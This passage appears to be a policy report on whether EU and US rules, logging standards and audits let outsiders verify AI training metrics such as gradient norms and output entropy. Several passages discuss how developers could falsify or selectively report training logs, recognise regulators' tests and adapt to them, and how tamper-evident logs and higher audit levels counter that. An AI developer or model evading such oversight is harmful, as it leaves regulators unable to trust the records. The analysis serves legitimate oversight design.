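| EU monitoring after sale, high-risk systems | Irrelevant, unless the system keeps learning | Accepted |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Accepted | Accepted |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Accepted | Accepted |
| US change plans for medical devices | Accepted | Accepted |
| California's frontier-model law | Irrelevant, unless the developer promises a limit | Irrelevant, unless the developer promises a limit |
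| US federal access before release | Terms not public | Terms not public |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The main duties for high-risk systems have not started. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. A type of system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities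 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

#### Event logs

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale and oversee its daily operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

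Developers of other systems have to decide what to log. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, advises them to base the choice on the system's purpose and risk assessment, so that the log reveals departures from safe operation. A developer whose risk assessment treats high output entropy as a warning sign would have good reason to log it. Gradient norms are poorly suited to such a log because most high-risk systems don't train while in use. The guide also suggests giving each training run a unique identifier, which would help an auditor find a deployed system's training log, if one exists.

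Some researchers want the law to require fuller logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, says typical logs record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that these are not enough because many serious failures come from how people and systems share work, for example when nobody is clear about who should check the output. More measurements from inside the network would not show how that work was shared.

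Developers, and the organisations that use their systems, must keep these logs for at least six months. An auditor who arrives a year later may find that the developer has legally deleted them. Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so a developer who wants to preserve a metric record should include it there.

#### Documentation and monitoring

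The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the documentation to describe the training methods, data, computing resources and the metrics used to measure accuracy and robustness. It also requires test logs, dated and signed by the people responsible. A log of gradient norms could support the description of training. If a developer used entropy to measure robustness, the documentation would have to name it and explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system.

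A signature on a test log makes someone answerable for it, but doesn't show that the numbers came from the real run. Often no outsider reads the documentation before the system goes on sale, because developers assess their own compliance for most of the uses listed in the Act, apart from biometrics.

After the sale, *Article 72* requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. It would be sensible to include drift in inputs or outputs. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, listing what each plan must contain, which could have included internal metrics. The European Parliament and Council replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that developers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. Developers of similar systems may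 therefore monitor quite different metrics.

#### What national authorities may see

The European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives national authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have already exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient.

To replay a training step, an authority would also need the weights from just before that step, and Article 74 doesn't mention those weights. Authorities keep their general powers under EU product law to demand data and technical information, so a request for saved weights might succeed. But the Act doesn't oblige developers to save weights during training, and a developer who kept only the final weights could not comply.

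### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The documentation must cover the training process, the main design choices and the computing power used. The Act does not list internal metrics among the required contents.

The Commission can request further information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because regulators need reliable information about a model and its training to judge whether the developer is meeting its duties. A developer who doesn't answer, or who sends incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine. The Commission could ask for a gradient log when it bears on one of the Act's duties, and sending a doctored copy would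 be risky, but a developer who never recorded gradient norms would have no log to send.

If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk that affects the EU as a whole, it can do its own evaluation of the model. *Article 92* mentions access through a programming interface, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, is much more specific. The Commission can request the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for everything that the company's own employees can access.

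With that access, the Commission's experts could measure output entropy, attention entropy or probe readings on prompts they chose. If they also had an earlier version of the weights, they could measure how far the model had drifted from it. They could not recover past gradient norms from the finished weights.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track its access. This makes it harder for the developer to recognise the tests and adapt to them. It also leaves gaps in any record meant to cover every answer, and a certificate for a whole period of service would have to allow for them.

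#### Inspections and orders to keep data

The Digital Omnibus gives further powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. These powers apply to most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. If a company obstructs an inspection or ignores a binding request for information, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

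The AI Office can also order a company to retain any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of metrics. An order issued before a training run could stop the developer from deleting the gradient log, but it probably couldn't make the developer create one, since the power covers only retaining data. An order issued after an incident would preserve only the data that still exists. The Office would also have to show that gradient norms are relevant to a duty in the Act, such as robustness. Its inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so they can't inspect machines elsewhere.

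### American rules

In 2011 guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers, to monitor models in use, and to document them well enough for a newcomer to understand how they work. Tracking drift in a credit model's inputs or outputs fits this guidance well. A bank could add a gradient log to the validation file, but the agencies didn't ask for one, and a bank that buys its model from a vendor may never see the log.

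Medical-device law comes closest to a bound agreed in advance. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise certain future changes to a device along with the device itself. In its December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. A manufacturer could write into the protocol that it will discard any retrained version whose outputs have drifted past a stated limit. The FDA would then have reviewed a limit on an internal metric before the run. In the guidance, though, the agency focuses mainly on how well the device performs and doesn't ask for limits on gradients or entropy.

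California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. It does not mention internal metrics, but it forbids materially false statements about whether a developer has followed its framework. A developer that promised in its framework to keep a metric within a limit could therefore face a penalty for falsely claiming to have done so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

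A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this works like licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government would not disclose the framework's details, and so outsiders can't tell whether the government asks for training logs. With access to the finished model and its token probabilities, government testers could measure output entropy, but not past gradient norms.

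### Logging standards

A technical standard could make it routine to record a metric without a new law. Under the AI Act, a system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If a logging standard listed output entropy, many developers would probably record it just to gain this presumption.

Such a list doesn't seem to be coming soon. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted a standard on AI system logging, 24970, which covers the logging functions a system should have and how to structure the entries. It is meant to be used with a risk-management process, so what gets logged depends largely on the developer's view of the risks, as it does under Article 12. Fields's interface does list internal metrics, but no standards body has adopted it.

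### What an audit can establish

A developer can also agree to show an auditor more than the law requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. The table shows the parts most relevant to a claim about training. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment starting soon after January 2026.

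| Level | What the auditor sees of training | What the audit can miss | Cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements about its training | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, some training data, computing records | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
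| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, all training data | Compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs and attestation from the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An auditor who sees only documents can conclude that a company has made a claim and that its documents are consistent with it. If the company supplies a chart of gradient norms, the auditor can check that the plotted values stay below the limit, but has to trust that the chart is genuine.

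Interviews and access to the system can reveal carelessness and selective reporting. The engineers who ran the training know how often they restarted it and which branches they discarded. An auditor who interviews several of them separately may hear about spikes missing from the chart. At AAL-2, auditors also repeat some of the company's tests and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one in service, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

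Technical verification can remove most of that assumption. At AAL-3, the auditor follows major training runs as they happen and checks logs whose origin can be confirmed cryptographically. At AAL-4, several independent teams also inspect the hardware for tampering, destroying some samples in the process, and try to defeat the verification system. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

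#### The level that a metric claim needs

Auditors need little access to check an output-entropy floor on a fixed list of prompts. At AAL-1 they already receive the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, so they can calculate the entropy. Confirming that customers get the same model requires AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold, so an entropy result should expire when the developer updates the model.

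An auditor needs much more evidence to verify that a gradient norm never exceeded its limit. At AAL-2, the auditor might receive only a sample of the training log, which could easily miss a spike that lasted one step. The full list of gradient norms takes up so little space that the auditor should ask for all of it.

If the developer might have falsified the log, the auditor needs at least AAL-3. But only a method that covers every step, such as measurement inside trusted hardware, can rule out even a single false entry. If the developer might tamper with the hardware, ruling that out requires AAL-4. A weaker claim, such as 99% of steps staying within the limit, is realistic at AAL-3.

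Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The audits they currently recommend would therefore not protect against a falsified gradient log. A company also can't move up to AAL-3 for a finished run, because it must commit to the log entries during the run.

### Should the law require metric records?

Fields makes the most direct case for metric records, arguing that regulators, insurers and customers currently have no way to check how a model behaved internally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training logs, though they don't call for limits on gradient norms. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework" because that has gone badly in other industries. They also argue that insurers and investors need reliable evidence as much as governments do.

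Records can also help investigators after an incident, which is one purpose of the event logs in Article 12. If a deployed model starts to fail on one kind of request and investigators suspect a fault in training, they could use a log of gradient norms to find a few unusual steps out of 100,000 and replay those first. Nobody can create this log afterwards without rerunning the training.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the AI Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and dismisses the Digital Omnibus as mostly a way to buy time. The European Parliament and Council concede that compliance has been more burdensome than they expected. A compulsory metric record would add to that burden. The log itself would cost very little, but proving that it is true could take 2–10% of a large run's budget, even with the sampled zero-knowledge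 proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed.

Companies also have secrets to protect. Even from a bare list of gradient norms, an outsider can tell how many steps a run took and may be able to detect restarts or changes in batch size. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential and that deeper access increases the risk of leaks and theft. Their remedies include having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and running tests in secure environments that protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, built with OpenMined software and protected Nvidia processors, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

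Another objection is that the metrics may have little to do with harm. Healthy models such as OPEN-1B would probably have failed a legal limit set at Fields's level of 10. Rao and colleagues also found that the gradient norm was not a reliable sign of harmful behaviour.

A limit written into law would also become outdated quickly. If the Digital Omnibus had set one in July 2026, the limit would have been almost 17 months old when the first high-risk duties began, and a new optimizer or a different batch size could have changed the normal range by then. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become box-ticking or fall behind the industry, and they want auditors to define the metrics and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has picked.

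The last two objections are strong arguments against a legal limit but much weaker ones against a duty to keep the log. A regulator could require developers of the largest models to record a few defined metrics at every step, deposit a hash of the log with an outside party at short intervals, and keep the log for as long as the technical documentation. This would cost little, and the developer could hold the log until investigators asked for it. Researchers could also compare logs from failed and successful runs to find out whether any limit is worth setting.
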